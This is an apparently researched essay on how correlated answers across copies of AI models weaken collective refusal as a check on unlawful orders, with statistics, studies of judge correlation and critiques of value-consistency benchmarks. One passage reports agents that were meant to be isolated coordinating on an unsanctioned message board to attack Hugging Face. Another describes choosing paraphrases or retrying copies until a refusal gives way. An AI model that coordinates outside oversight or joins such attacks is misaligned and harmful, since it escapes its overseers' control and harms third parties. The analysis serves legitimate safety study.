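Suppose that N copies receive the same randomly chosen prompt. With yes and no coded as 1 and 0 as before, let σ² be the variance of a single answer and r the correlation between the answers of any two copies. The variance of the average answer is

Var(X̄) = (1/N²) · [Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] = (σ²/N) · [1 + (N − 1)r].

In the first pair of square brackets, Nσ² comes from the copies taken singly and N(N − 1)rσ² from the pairs of copies. The average of M fully independent answers would have a variance of σ²/M. Setting the two variances equal and solving for M gives the number of independent answers that would be worth as much as N correlated ones:

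N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

The formula for the effective number of independent decisions comes from survey research, where the statistician Leslie Kish set it out in 1965. Neighbors tend to give similar answers, so a hundred interviews on one street provide less information about a country than a hundred interviews spread across it.

Here r is the intraclass correlation, with prompts as the things measured and copies as the repetitions, so it equals the share of the variance that comes from wording. The results for the two models are:

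| | r | 20 copies | 1,000 copies | Upper limit, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model W | 0.81 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Model S | 0.05 | 10.5 | 20.6 | 21 |

Twenty copies of W are equivalent to little more than one independent decision, and adding another 980 makes almost no difference. The figures for S are much less certain, because its small wording effect may be due to chance. If the true r is 0, a thousand copies of S make a thousand independent decisions. Even a tiny correlation greatly reduces that number in a group this large, to about 500 if r is 0.001 and 91 if r is 0.01. A test would need a great many samples to distinguish these values of r.

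Sampling settings also affect r. At temperature 0, all of W's variance lies between prompts, so r is 1 and any number of copies makes only one independent decision.

The range of prompts matters just as much. Suppose we add four prompts about a plainly lawful order, which S always carries out. S answers the clerk question as before, but its answers now differ more between prompts, so r rises from 0.05 to 0.22 and the effective number of independent decisions among 20 copies falls from 10.5 to 3.9. An effective number is meaningful only together with a description of the prompts used to calculate it.

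Twenty copies of S are also independent only in the statistical sense. They have the same information and tendencies and differ only in their random draws, whereas twenty clerks who think about an order separately may notice different problems with it. One copy's refusal might stop an unlawful order, but a model that refuses at random would stop lawful orders too.

### How many refusals are enough

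The effective number describes how much the average answer varies. The many-people check depends on something else, namely how likely it is that enough copies refuse. For 20 copies of each model, the probabilities are:

| | At least 1 refuses | At least 10 refuse | All 20 refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model W, one random paraphrase for all copies | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Model S, one random paraphrase for all copies | 99.4% | 12% | almost 0% |
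| Either model, a separate random paraphrase for each copy | 99.9% | 5% | almost 0% |

If a single refusal is enough to stop the order, W is a much weaker check than S when all copies get the same paraphrase, because half the time that paraphrase is one of the two that no copy of W refuses. Giving each copy its own randomly chosen paraphrase removes the difference, because each copy of either model then has an independent 30 percent chance of refusing.

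The ranking reverses if stopping the order takes ten refusals. Copies of S average about six refusals out of 20 and seldom reach ten, whereas copies of W all refuse whenever they get the fourth paraphrase. Correlation makes very low and very high numbers of refusals more likely, so whether it strengthens or weakens the check depends on how many refusals the check needs.

A person's refusal can matter a great deal because that person may warn others or go to court. A copy of a model that declines in its own conversation may be unable to do either, and the person giving the order can give the same order to another copy. Larsen estimates that, among requests with at least one full compliance, two attempts would typically be enough to get a harmful answer, so a single refusal may do little to prevent one.

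The table also assumes a randomly chosen paraphrase. Someone who wants the order carried out could try all four in private and then use the one that works best. With the first or second paraphrase, no copy of W would refuse. With the paraphrases that work best on S, each copy would still have a 20 percent chance of refusing, so the probability that at least one of 20 refuses would be 98.8 percent. Giving each copy a different paraphrase is a safeguard only if someone else controls the prompts, since a person who wants the order carried out has no reason to do it.

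### When every answer is the same

A model that carries out every order, or refuses every order, has no variance in its answers, so r and the effective number are undefined. In either case, we learn no more from a thousand copies than from one, but the formula can't show this or distinguish between the two models.

Near-unanimous answers produce unstable estimates. If a model answered yes in 19 of the 20 samples in the clerk test, the single no would make r 0.16, and 20 copies would seem to make only 5 independent decisions. If all 20 answers were yes, r would be undefined. Researchers who drop undefined cases from an average leave out the items on which copies agree most, which makes the copies look more independent than they are.

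A high effective number of independent decisions doesn't guarantee that the copies are a strong check on orders. Suppose a model carries out an order 99.9 percent of the time under every wording. Its copies decide independently, so the correlation r is 0, but the chance that at least one of 20 copies refuses is only about 2 percent.

Dependence between copies is desirable when an order would cause serious harm, because the best outcome is that every copy refuses it under every wording. If 20 copies each refused independently 95 percent of the time, their effective number would be 20, but there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one complied. That independence is a defect if one copy's compliance is enough to cause the harm. Unanimous refusal involves as much dependence as unanimous compliance, but it is desirable only for orders that ought to be refused. The same uniformity would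 be a fault in a model that wrongly refused lawful work.

### Repeated answers from one model

Measurements of real models show the same combination of conditional independence and marginal correlation. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether answers to 250 reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged every item ten times at temperature 0.7 under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgments in all.

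On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the intraclass correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten ratings therefore carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and more ratings could not have raised this above 2. At the median correlation across all settings, a researcher who treated the ten ratings as independent would report a standard error about 2.7 times too small.

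Zhang and Martinez model these data by giving each item its own probability of acceptance. Given that probability, the ten ratings are independent, just as samples from one paraphrase are. A common statistical method makes the stronger assumption that ratings are independent once we know whether the answer is right. In 42 settings, that method's 95 percent intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the value based on human labels.

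Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested both senses of independence directly. They used Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Fifteen open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions in teams of 2 to 30 copies. The researchers measured each error in powers of ten and split it into three parts:

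eⱼₖ = μ + cⱼ + uⱼₖ.

Here μ is the model's overall bias, cⱼ is the additional error that all its answers to question j share, and uⱼₖ is the deviation of the k-th answer. If A is the variance of the shared errors and B the average variance of the deviations, the average of N answers has an expected squared error of

μ² + A + B/N.

Adding copies reduces only the last term. The correlation between two answers from the same model is A/(A + B). Across the questions it was 0.906, so a team of 30 was equivalent to 1.10 independent answers. But once the question and the run were fixed, the remaining deviations of two copies on the same team were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032.

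A team of 30 copies had a typical error only 1.7 percent smaller than a single copy's. If the answers to each question had been unbiased as well as independent, the error would have been 74 to 79 percent smaller. Answers from copies of a model can be independent by every test on a fixed question and still share nearly the same error.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also caution against treating a lower correlation as an improvement. An agent that answers more erratically has a larger B, which lowers the correlation without reducing the shared error. They therefore credit a change only if it lowers A and also improves the team's accuracy. For a check on power, the equivalent would be to test whether a change makes copies refuse unlawful orders more often, rather than whether it makes their refusals less predictable.

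### Panels of different models

Using different models instead of copies of one model helps, but their answers are still far from independent. In the Fermi test, answers from two different models correlated at 0.591. At that correlation, 30 different models would provide only as much information as 1.65 independent answers.

Larger commercial models show the same pattern. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation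 would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The models' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model and about 94 percent in a simulation with independent votes. Some shared errors are unavoidable because some pairs are harder than others, but Kohli's measure of difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of the gap between the simulation and the actual vote.

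People disagreed about many of Kohli's sentence pairs, as they do about value questions. Across the study's three datasets, the effective number was 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 for human annotators, compared with 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5 for the models. People's errors were correlated too, though less than the models'. The annotators faced no risk in labeling sentences, so these figures are weak evidence of how independently soldiers or officials would refuse an order.

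Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found more independence in a panel of weaker judges. They made ten judges by giving each of five open-weight models two prompt styles, and asked each judge to choose the better of two responses. On 1,133 pairs, the average error correlation was 0.21, making the ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, making the three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Models this accurate make few errors on 400 pairs, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval for the correlation of 0.42 to 0.68. Even at the lower end, the three would be equivalent to only 1.6 independent judges.

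The same three models also judged 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training. Their average accuracy was only 71 percent, and their errors correlated at 0.60. This task is closer to a value judgment than sentence logic is, but each pair still had a human label that counted as correct.

Hossain and colleagues show that a single average correlation can hide which judges are correlated. If a few judges share a weakness that the others lack, the average correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. A more independent panel can also be less accurate. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the 11-judge panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models from different companies.

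Kohli also cites Jiang and colleagues' 2025 study of what they call the "artificial hivemind", which found that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, both within and across model families. Similar answers to such questions don't necessarily mean that models make similar decisions. Tieman and Markou (2026) tested a closely related question in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by comparing 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts with their wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

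Similarity of meaning between two models' open-ended answers poorly predicted whether the models shared wrong answers. Chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for the pairs furthest apart. A second measure predicted shared wrong answers better. It uses a file-compression program to detect patterns that two texts share, then removes the similarity that comes only from using the same characters equally often. Agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs on this measure to 0.086 for the least similar. Even the least similar pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would produce, so differences in the meaning or patterns of what models write don't prove that they decide independently.

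Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on systems of many AI agents, concludes that unanimous agreement in an ambiguous or novel situation should be a warning sign. It cites a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 percent of the time. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time.

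### From shared errors to shared stances

All of these studies measure errors, so they don't count agreement on correct answers as correlation. Two judges who are always right give identical answers but have no errors to correlate. For value questions, we can apply the formula to the stances themselves, as in the clerk example, but then a shared refusal to run over a pedestrian counts as dependence, just as a shared prejudice does. Correlations between stances will therefore tend to be high on any test with many clear-cut items.

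In Larsen's refusal data, about three quarters of the requests never changed label. Suppose that, in a hypothetical case with similar proportions, a model always refuses 70 percent of requests, always complies with 10 percent, and refuses the remaining 20 percent half the time. Over this collection r is 0.69, and 20 copies of the model are equivalent to 1.4 independent decisions. The copies decide independently on each borderline request and are unanimous on all the others.

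### Shared prompts and information

Copies given the same prompt share its effects. The Fermi study demonstrated this by accident. Some models ran with two versions of the instructions, and all members of a team received the same version. Two teammates' deviations from each question's average correlated at up to 0.65, in the case of Qwen3 8B. The correlation nearly disappeared when deviations were measured from the average for the question and the run, because it came from the shared instructions and not from teammates influencing each other.

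Varying the prompt doesn't always produce independence. Hossain and colleagues included each model in their panel twice, once with each prompt style. The error correlation between two versions of the same model was 0.08 lower than between different models on one dataset, but 0.19 higher on another. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each agent in a team its own instructions, and the team's accuracy improved, but the result wasn't significant after correcting for the number of tests. Separate paraphrases work perfectly for W because its answers depend so heavily on wording, but they would do nothing for a model that complies under every wording.

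Shared information can have the same effect as a shared prompt. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, study this in simulated financial markets. They write the variance of the average action, after removing each agent's response to the true value of an asset, as

(1 − r)σ²/N + rσ².

This is another form of the earlier expression for the variance of an average. The first part shrinks as agents are added, but the second does not, so the variance cannot fall below it. For seven models in 64 trading scenarios, this minimum was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model.

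They then filled a market with copies of one model and random traders, and placed the same eight comments in every copy's prompt. When the comments were neutral, every trade moved the price toward the asset's true value, but when they claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high, only 42 to 68 percent of trades did, depending on the model. In a market of only copies, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times the baseline. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result shows obedience to a shared instruction as much as a shared error of judgment. That makes it more relevant to the question of orders, because whoever controls the information that all copies receive can move them together without changing the model.

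Ross and colleagues also report that more capable models behave more alike. They base this on 21 pairs formed from seven models. Because each model appears in six pairs, the pairs aren't independent, and the reported statistical significance is probably overstated.

### Agents that communicate

Everything so far assumes that copies answer separately. If they can read each other's messages, one copy's answer can change another's, and even conditional independence no longer holds. A value of r estimated from separate conversations will then usually understate how much the copies depend on each other.

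Communication can create agreement without adding information. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let the agents in a team see each other's estimates and revise their own, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of the team's answers by 93 percent. The error the agents shared hardly changed, and agents that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much. An observer who saw only the final answers would find near-perfect agreement and might mistake it for strong evidence. On a value question, the observer would have no correct answer to check the agreement against.

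In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents communicated with each other during a test of hacking skills, although they were supposed to work in isolation and the test was not designed to study communication. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 700 took part in the attack.

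About 58 percent of the communicating agents joined, and about 500 did not. Copies of one model given similar tasks can evidently behave differently. But the 700 that joined did not make 700 independent decisions, because they could read the same board, where more than 70,000 messages circulated. The other 500 did not necessarily refuse, since some may have been busy with other work or may never have seen a message about the attack. One agent reportedly stayed out because it considered the activity malicious.

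We can't estimate r from a single incident. If each agent had decided independently with a 58 percent chance of joining, the share that joined would nearly always fall between 55 and 61 percent if the incident were repeated. If a few early messages had persuaded most of the others, the share might be 5 percent one time and 95 percent the next. Either process could have produced the one count of 700, just as we can't tell from a single paraphrase whether a model resembles W or S. To tell the two processes apart, researchers would have to run many groups of agents separately, in a safe simulation, and compare how much the share varies between groups with the variation expected by chance.

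The roughly 500 agents that stayed out also didn't prevent the attack. Among people, needing many participants acts as a check partly because those who refuse can withhold something essential or alert someone who could intervene. Here, 700 willing agents were enough to carry out the attack, and they needed nothing from the rest.

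## How benchmark design raises or lowers measured consistency

The same model can look consistent or inconsistent depending on how a benchmark collects and summarizes its answers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 the Political Compass Test with ten slightly different wordings of the instruction. The test has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and places a respondent on an economic axis and a social axis. Both models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart every time, so reporting only the quarter would have made them look consistent. But Mistral switched between agreeing and disagreeing across wordings on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23.

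Averaging over items hides changes on individual items when they cancel out. The models still moved within their quarter of the chart. For each model, the two wordings that produced the most distant positions put it further apart on the chart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were in 2020.

Sampling noise is just as easy to miss when a benchmark takes only one sample per item or runs at temperature 0. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 earlier studies that gave language models this test. Eight didn't report their sampling settings, and six of those probably ran each prompt once at a temperature above 0. A model like S could get a different score each time such a study was run, and readers couldn't tell how much the scores would vary.

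### When yes always means the same side

A test that combines related questions can detect a model that answers yes to everything, but only if yes supports the topic in some questions and opposes it in others. In Moore and colleagues' ValueConsistency dataset, yes supports the topic in 65 percent of the controversial US questions in English and in 94 percent of the uncontroversial ones.

The uncontroversial set has about 79 questions on 20 topics, so yes means opposition in only about five of the questions. A model that always said yes would have a perfect topic score on at least 15 of the 20 topics, and its average inconsistency by the study's formula would be 0.1 or less. On the controversial topics, its average would be about 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.46, if the questions where yes means opposition are spread evenly across those topics. The model would seem to have firm principles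 only on uncontroversial topics.

The chat models in the study did not always say yes, since Llama 3 averaged only 0.19 on the controversial topics. A weaker tendency to say yes could still explain part of the gap between the two kinds of topic. The paraphrase scores are better evidence that the gap is real, because rewording a question doesn't change which side yes supports.

Reversed questions expose yes-saying directly. A reversed question asks about the same issue from the opposite direction, so a respondent with a firm stance has to switch from yes to no. Four invented models show how the answers separate a stance from a bias:

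| | Yes to "Should the clerk carry out the order?" | Yes to "Should the clerk refuse the order?" | Support for carrying it out | Bias toward yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm model | 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Undecided model | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Yes-sayer | 100% | 100% | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| No-sayer | 0% | 0% | 0.5 | −0.5 |

If p is the share of yes answers to the original question and q the share to the reversed one, support is (p + 1 − q)/2 and the bias toward yes is (p + q − 1)/2. With only the original question, a model that says yes to everything would look the same as one that firmly holds the view.

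In an early test of this kind, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (*You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, 2023) asked models whether they agreed with 693 statements from 39 psychological questionnaires. Most of the 15 models in the consistency test kept their answer on more than 70 percent of statements when the researchers swapped the order of "yes" and "no". When the researchers reversed the meaning of the statements, ten of the 15 switched their answers only about as often as chance, or less. BLOOMZ-1B1 answered consistently whether the options were "yes" and "no" or "true" and "false", but it also gave much the same answers to the reversed statements.

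Only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and one open model, Flan-T5-XL, scored at least 60 percent on all the checks. These models are now obsolete, but newer models still have the same problem.

### How much of a profile is bias?

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured the bias in 56 models, ten of them proprietary. They describe the answer of respondent i to item j as

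xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θᵢ is the trait the questionnaire is supposed to measure, bᵢ is the respondent's bias toward one end of the scale, and εᵢⱼ is noise. The sign kⱼ is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reversed one, so the trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. Half the difference between a respondent's averages on the two kinds of item, plus m, estimates the trait, and half their sum, minus m, estimates the bias.

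A model that answers 4 to both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" on a scale from 1 to 5 has an estimated anxiety of 3, the midpoint, and a bias toward agreeing of +1. A model that answers 4 and 2 has an estimated anxiety of 4 and no bias. If the questionnaire contained only items like the first, both models would look equally anxious.

Meyer and colleagues gave models a 300-item personality questionnaire, with about half the items reversed, and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. People who scored high on the ordinary items tended to score low on the reversed ones, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five personality traits, while the correlations among models were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number for every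 item. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones but more biased than the average person.

These percentages describe differences between models. If training had given all 56 models similar traits, even a modest bias would account for most of the remaining variation. The result therefore doesn't show that any one model lacks a stable disposition. The questionnaires measured personality and attitudes to risk rather than moral or political stances.

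The choice of questionnaire items can create an apparent personality profile. A model that tends to agree with any statement would score as anxious if every item resembled "I worry about things" and as calm if every item were the opposite of that. Either questionnaire would also appear reliable, because a bias shared across items inflates Cronbach's alpha. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, the share of items on which the trait and the bias push answers in opposite directions almost entirely predicted how reliable an instrument seemed.

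### Bias in the other direction

Benchmark designers can't assume that models lean toward yes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models to classify legal texts, first by choosing between two named options and then by answering yes or no. People are estimated to lean toward agreement by about 10 percent. In English, the models instead rejected the first option 31 to 203 percent more often when asked a yes/no question. No clear pattern emerged in German or Polish.

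Braun's counts for a reversed question seem to contradict his conclusion that models lean toward the word "no" whatever it means. GPT-4o picked the first option 2,129 times in the neutral version. When the question became "Do you disagree?" with that option, a consistent model would have said "no" 2,129 times, but GPT-4o did so only 1,476 times. The other four models also said "no" less often than their neutral answers implied. Braun finds an increase because he compares the 1,476 noes with the 1,265 times GPT-4o had picked the second option, which means the opposite of "no" here. The English counts fit a tendency to reject the statement, whether the rejection is worded as "yes" or "no". They may also reflect a preference for the first option in the neutral version.

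Huang's experiment, by contrast, found a strong bias toward the word "no" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The direction and source of such biases evidently depend on the model and the question, so a test needs reversed items even when nobody expects a bias toward "yes".

Adding "not" doesn't always reverse an item's meaning. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) pairs "They should" with "They should not" in 14 ethical scenarios, and points out that the only incoherent combination of answers is accepting both. Someone who rejects both may think the action is allowed but not required. "It is permissible" and "it is forbidden" make a cleaner pair, because exactly one should be true.

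This affects how to read *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), in which open-source models endorsed an action 29 percent of the time when the prompt said people should do it, and 80 percent of the time when it said they should not. The second figure appears to count every rejection of "should not" as an endorsement of the action. The paper suggests that models overlook the "not". A model that did so would reject the negated statement as often as the original, or 71 percent of the time, which is not far from the observed 80. But a bias toward answering "no" would produce the same pattern, and a coherent view that the action is optional would produce part of it.

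### Strict matching and unreliable judges

Other design choices create inconsistency that isn't in the model, such as a scoring program that recognizes only certain forms of an answer. If a model answers "B" to one prompt and "the second option" to another, a program that looks for a letter records a change. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts arises this way.

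They ran seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates for each. The conventional way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options. On ARC-Challenge, a set of such questions about science, Gemma 2's accuracy under this method ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a language model instead judged whether Gemma 2's written answers matched the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. (The paper gives the new range as 0.17, but 12 scores spanning that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.03, so the true range is probably 0.017.) The rankings of four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

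Crude matching makes rankings unstable across templates, and better matching rules can fix this without a judge. On mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognizes equivalent expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's.

However, the verdicts on many individual questions changed even though the averages were steady. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. At least one template changed the verdict of right or wrong on 27 percent of the questions, and on 48 percent in the hardest multiple-choice set. Hua and colleagues take the agreement on the other 73 percent overall as support for their argument, and it is good evidence that average accuracy is stable. But 27 percent is considerable for someone who wants to know whether a model will answer one particular question the same way.

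Judges also introduce errors, as Larsen's refusal data showed. In Hua and colleagues' tests, two judges mostly gave similar results, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers the standard deviation between templates was 0.005 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.020 with Gemini itself, so the same answers looked four times as sensitive to the template. If a judge mislabels 2 percent of answers at random, a model that never changes its stance will seem to change it on 18 percent of items with ten answers each.

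Unusual formats can have an even larger effect. In Shu and colleagues' study, Falcon 7B gave a valid answer to every question in one format and to none when the prompt had a single space after its last colon. If a researcher counts a missing answer as a change, or drops it without saying so, the space changes the consistency score even though the model may still favor the same answers.

Errors in the answer key can do the same. In Moore and colleagues' table, yes means support in 35 percent of cases for the Chinese translations of the controversial US questions, compared with 65 percent for the English, German and Japanese versions. Translation shouldn't change this figure, and swapping the two labels would turn 65 into 35. The mistake may be only in the table. If the labels in the data are swapped, a model that gives the same answer in Chinese and English would count as changing sides.

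### How different the prompts are

Hua and colleagues studied questions with correct answers, which a judge can compare with what the model wrote. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested whether value questions are equally robust. They gave models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families three sets of factual questions and three sets of value questions, including the Political Compass Test. The models had to choose a labeled option at temperature 0, so differences in free-text phrasing can't explain the results. The score is the modal share across the variants of each question:

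| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Value questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Different option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Different layout | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Different option order | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |

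The same models would score 0.93 for consistency on value questions if a benchmark only replaced words with near-synonyms, but 0.74 if it changed the layout. Near-identical paraphrases thus test little and make a model look consistent.

The figures for option order need checking. The most common answer to a question is always at least as common as the correct one, so average consistency can't be lower than average accuracy. A consistency score of 0.485 would therefore mean that the models got fewer than half of the reordered factual questions right. But in Hua and colleagues' tests, small models from the same four families got 83 to 90 percent right on ARC-Challenge. Kamal and colleagues' models may have been weak, since their sizes aren't reported. Or the comparison may have used the option letters without tracking which option each letter stood for, in which case a model that always chose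 "agree" would count as inconsistent.

Excluding option order reduces the average gap between factual and value questions from 0.062 to 0.046. Crude scoring can therefore exaggerate sensitivity to prompts, as Hua and colleagues found, but it doesn't fully explain the sensitivity on value questions. A fact gives the model a reason to repeat the same answer, while a model without a firm view may treat the layout or labels as a hint about what the user wants.

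Some prompt changes that look trivial also change the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had five models compare job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They told the models to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and treated any difference in a model's preferences as instability. But an applicant and an employer may reasonably want different things from a letter, so some of that difference could be a sensible response to the role.

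### Forced choice

Most tests of values require the model to pick a side. Ten of the 12 studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed used an instruction meant to force a choice, because the Political Compass Test has no neutral option. Without such an instruction, none of the ten models they tested picked a single option every time. The most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one for 76 percent of the propositions, while Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never did. In a sample of 100 answers that did not pick a single option, 63 argued for both sides, 22 argued for one side and six were refusals.

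Forcing a model to choose a side can create inconsistency. The version of GPT-3.5 that contradicted itself on 23 propositions did so after the prompt said the user would lose their job if it didn't choose. Without that pressure, it picked a side on only one of the 62 propositions, and its usual response, declining to take a side, was extremely consistent. The contradictions show that its forced choices were partly arbitrary, but not that it wavers in ordinary conversations.

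Forcing a model to choose can also create an apparent value. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues later repeated the comparison for 11 countries with two rating scales. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, GPT-4o again ranked the countries unequally. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored 0.50.

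Khan and colleagues argue that the ranking is a product of the question format. The neutral answers are consistent, but they don't prove that the model would treat people equally if it had to decide. A person who says they have no preference between job applicants may still show one when hiring. The forced answers may be more informative if a model has to allocate scarce medicine, and the neutral ones are more informative if it only discusses the topic. A benchmark that includes both formats can report both. If it includes only one, readers may mistake a polite default for a principle, or see prejudice in a choice the model made only because it had to pick someone.

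### Short and long answers

Most users don't ask models multiple-choice questions, and free text can bring out different stances. Röttger and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 to write blog posts, opinion pieces and other texts on the 62 propositions, and told them to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in its texts, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model shifted from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

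This one-sided pattern suggests a bias in at least one of the formats. The models may have chosen "agree" too readily when given options, or it may have been easier for them to write against a proposition than for it. Either bias would also make the models' measured politics differ between the two formats. Reversed propositions would have helped distinguish response bias from a real change of opinion, but the study didn't include them in this comparison.

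In the free-text format, Mistral contradicted itself on ten propositions and GPT-3.5 on 13. The judge, GPT-4, matched human labels on 99 of 100 answers from Mistral and all 100 from GPT-3.5. With ten answers per proposition, a 1 percent error rate would produce about five false contradictions among 62 propositions if every error turned agreement into disagreement or the reverse. Some of Mistral's ten contradictions may therefore come from judging errors, though confusing a stance with a neutral answer wouldn't create one.

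The length of a free-text answer matters too. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) tested five families of small models on 1,360 everyday dilemmas. For short answers, the model chose between two actions, each linked in the dataset to values such as honesty or privacy. Nair and Wang inferred how strongly the model preferred each of 301 values from all its choices, using an algorithm that rates individual players from the results of team games. For long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of importance, and values that appeared earlier counted as more important.

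The two rankings of values correlated only weakly, though training the models to follow human preferences improved the match somewhat. Answers with 10 arguments resembled those with 20 more than either resembled those with five. When the researchers sampled ten long answers per question at temperature 0.9, the models ranked values more consistently on the everyday dilemmas than on survey questions about topics such as crime and automation. The choice of subject therefore affects the score here too.

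Nair and Wang's result is weaker evidence of inconsistent values than it appears. Both rankings are indirect, and noise in either one lowers the correlation between them. One family, OLMo 7B, gave inconsistent answers even across samples of the same prompt, so its short and long answers were unlikely to match. The methods also measure different things. A model that chooses honesty over privacy in one case need not mention honesty first in an essay to be consistent.

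### Do survey answers reveal stable values?

Röttger and colleagues compare the Political Compass Test to a spinning arrow, and Khan and colleagues describe models' cultural preferences as erratic. Moore and colleagues, by contrast, call large models relatively consistent. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) also defends the use of the Political Compass Test, citing a 2024 study by David Rozado in which models leaned in the same direction on many political questionnaires. The studies differ in what they tested and what they counted:

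| | Models | What changed | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 in the paraphrase test | instruction, answer format | any contradiction among ten wordings |
| Khan and colleagues | five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | option order, answer format, role, request for reasons | shift in the average rating |
| Moore and colleagues | mainly models with 34 billion parameters or more | question wording, related questions, language, answer format | distance between answer probabilities |

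Putting the results on the same scale removes part of the disagreement. Röttger and colleagues' test counts a proposition as contradictory even if only one of the ten wordings gives a different answer. Mistral had 14 contradictory propositions, so its average modal share could be anywhere from 0.89, if all 14 split five to five, to 0.98, if all 14 split nine to one. GPT-3.5 had 23, which gives a range of 0.81 to 0.96. Moore and colleagues might well have called such models relatively consistent.

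Rozado's finding could also hold if many individual answers changed, because it concerns the direction of a total score. Both models that Röttger and colleagues tested kept that direction while contradicting themselves on individual propositions. Rozado's study was also one of those that forced models to choose an answer. A response bias can affect every questionnaire that shares a format, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement across different formats would be.

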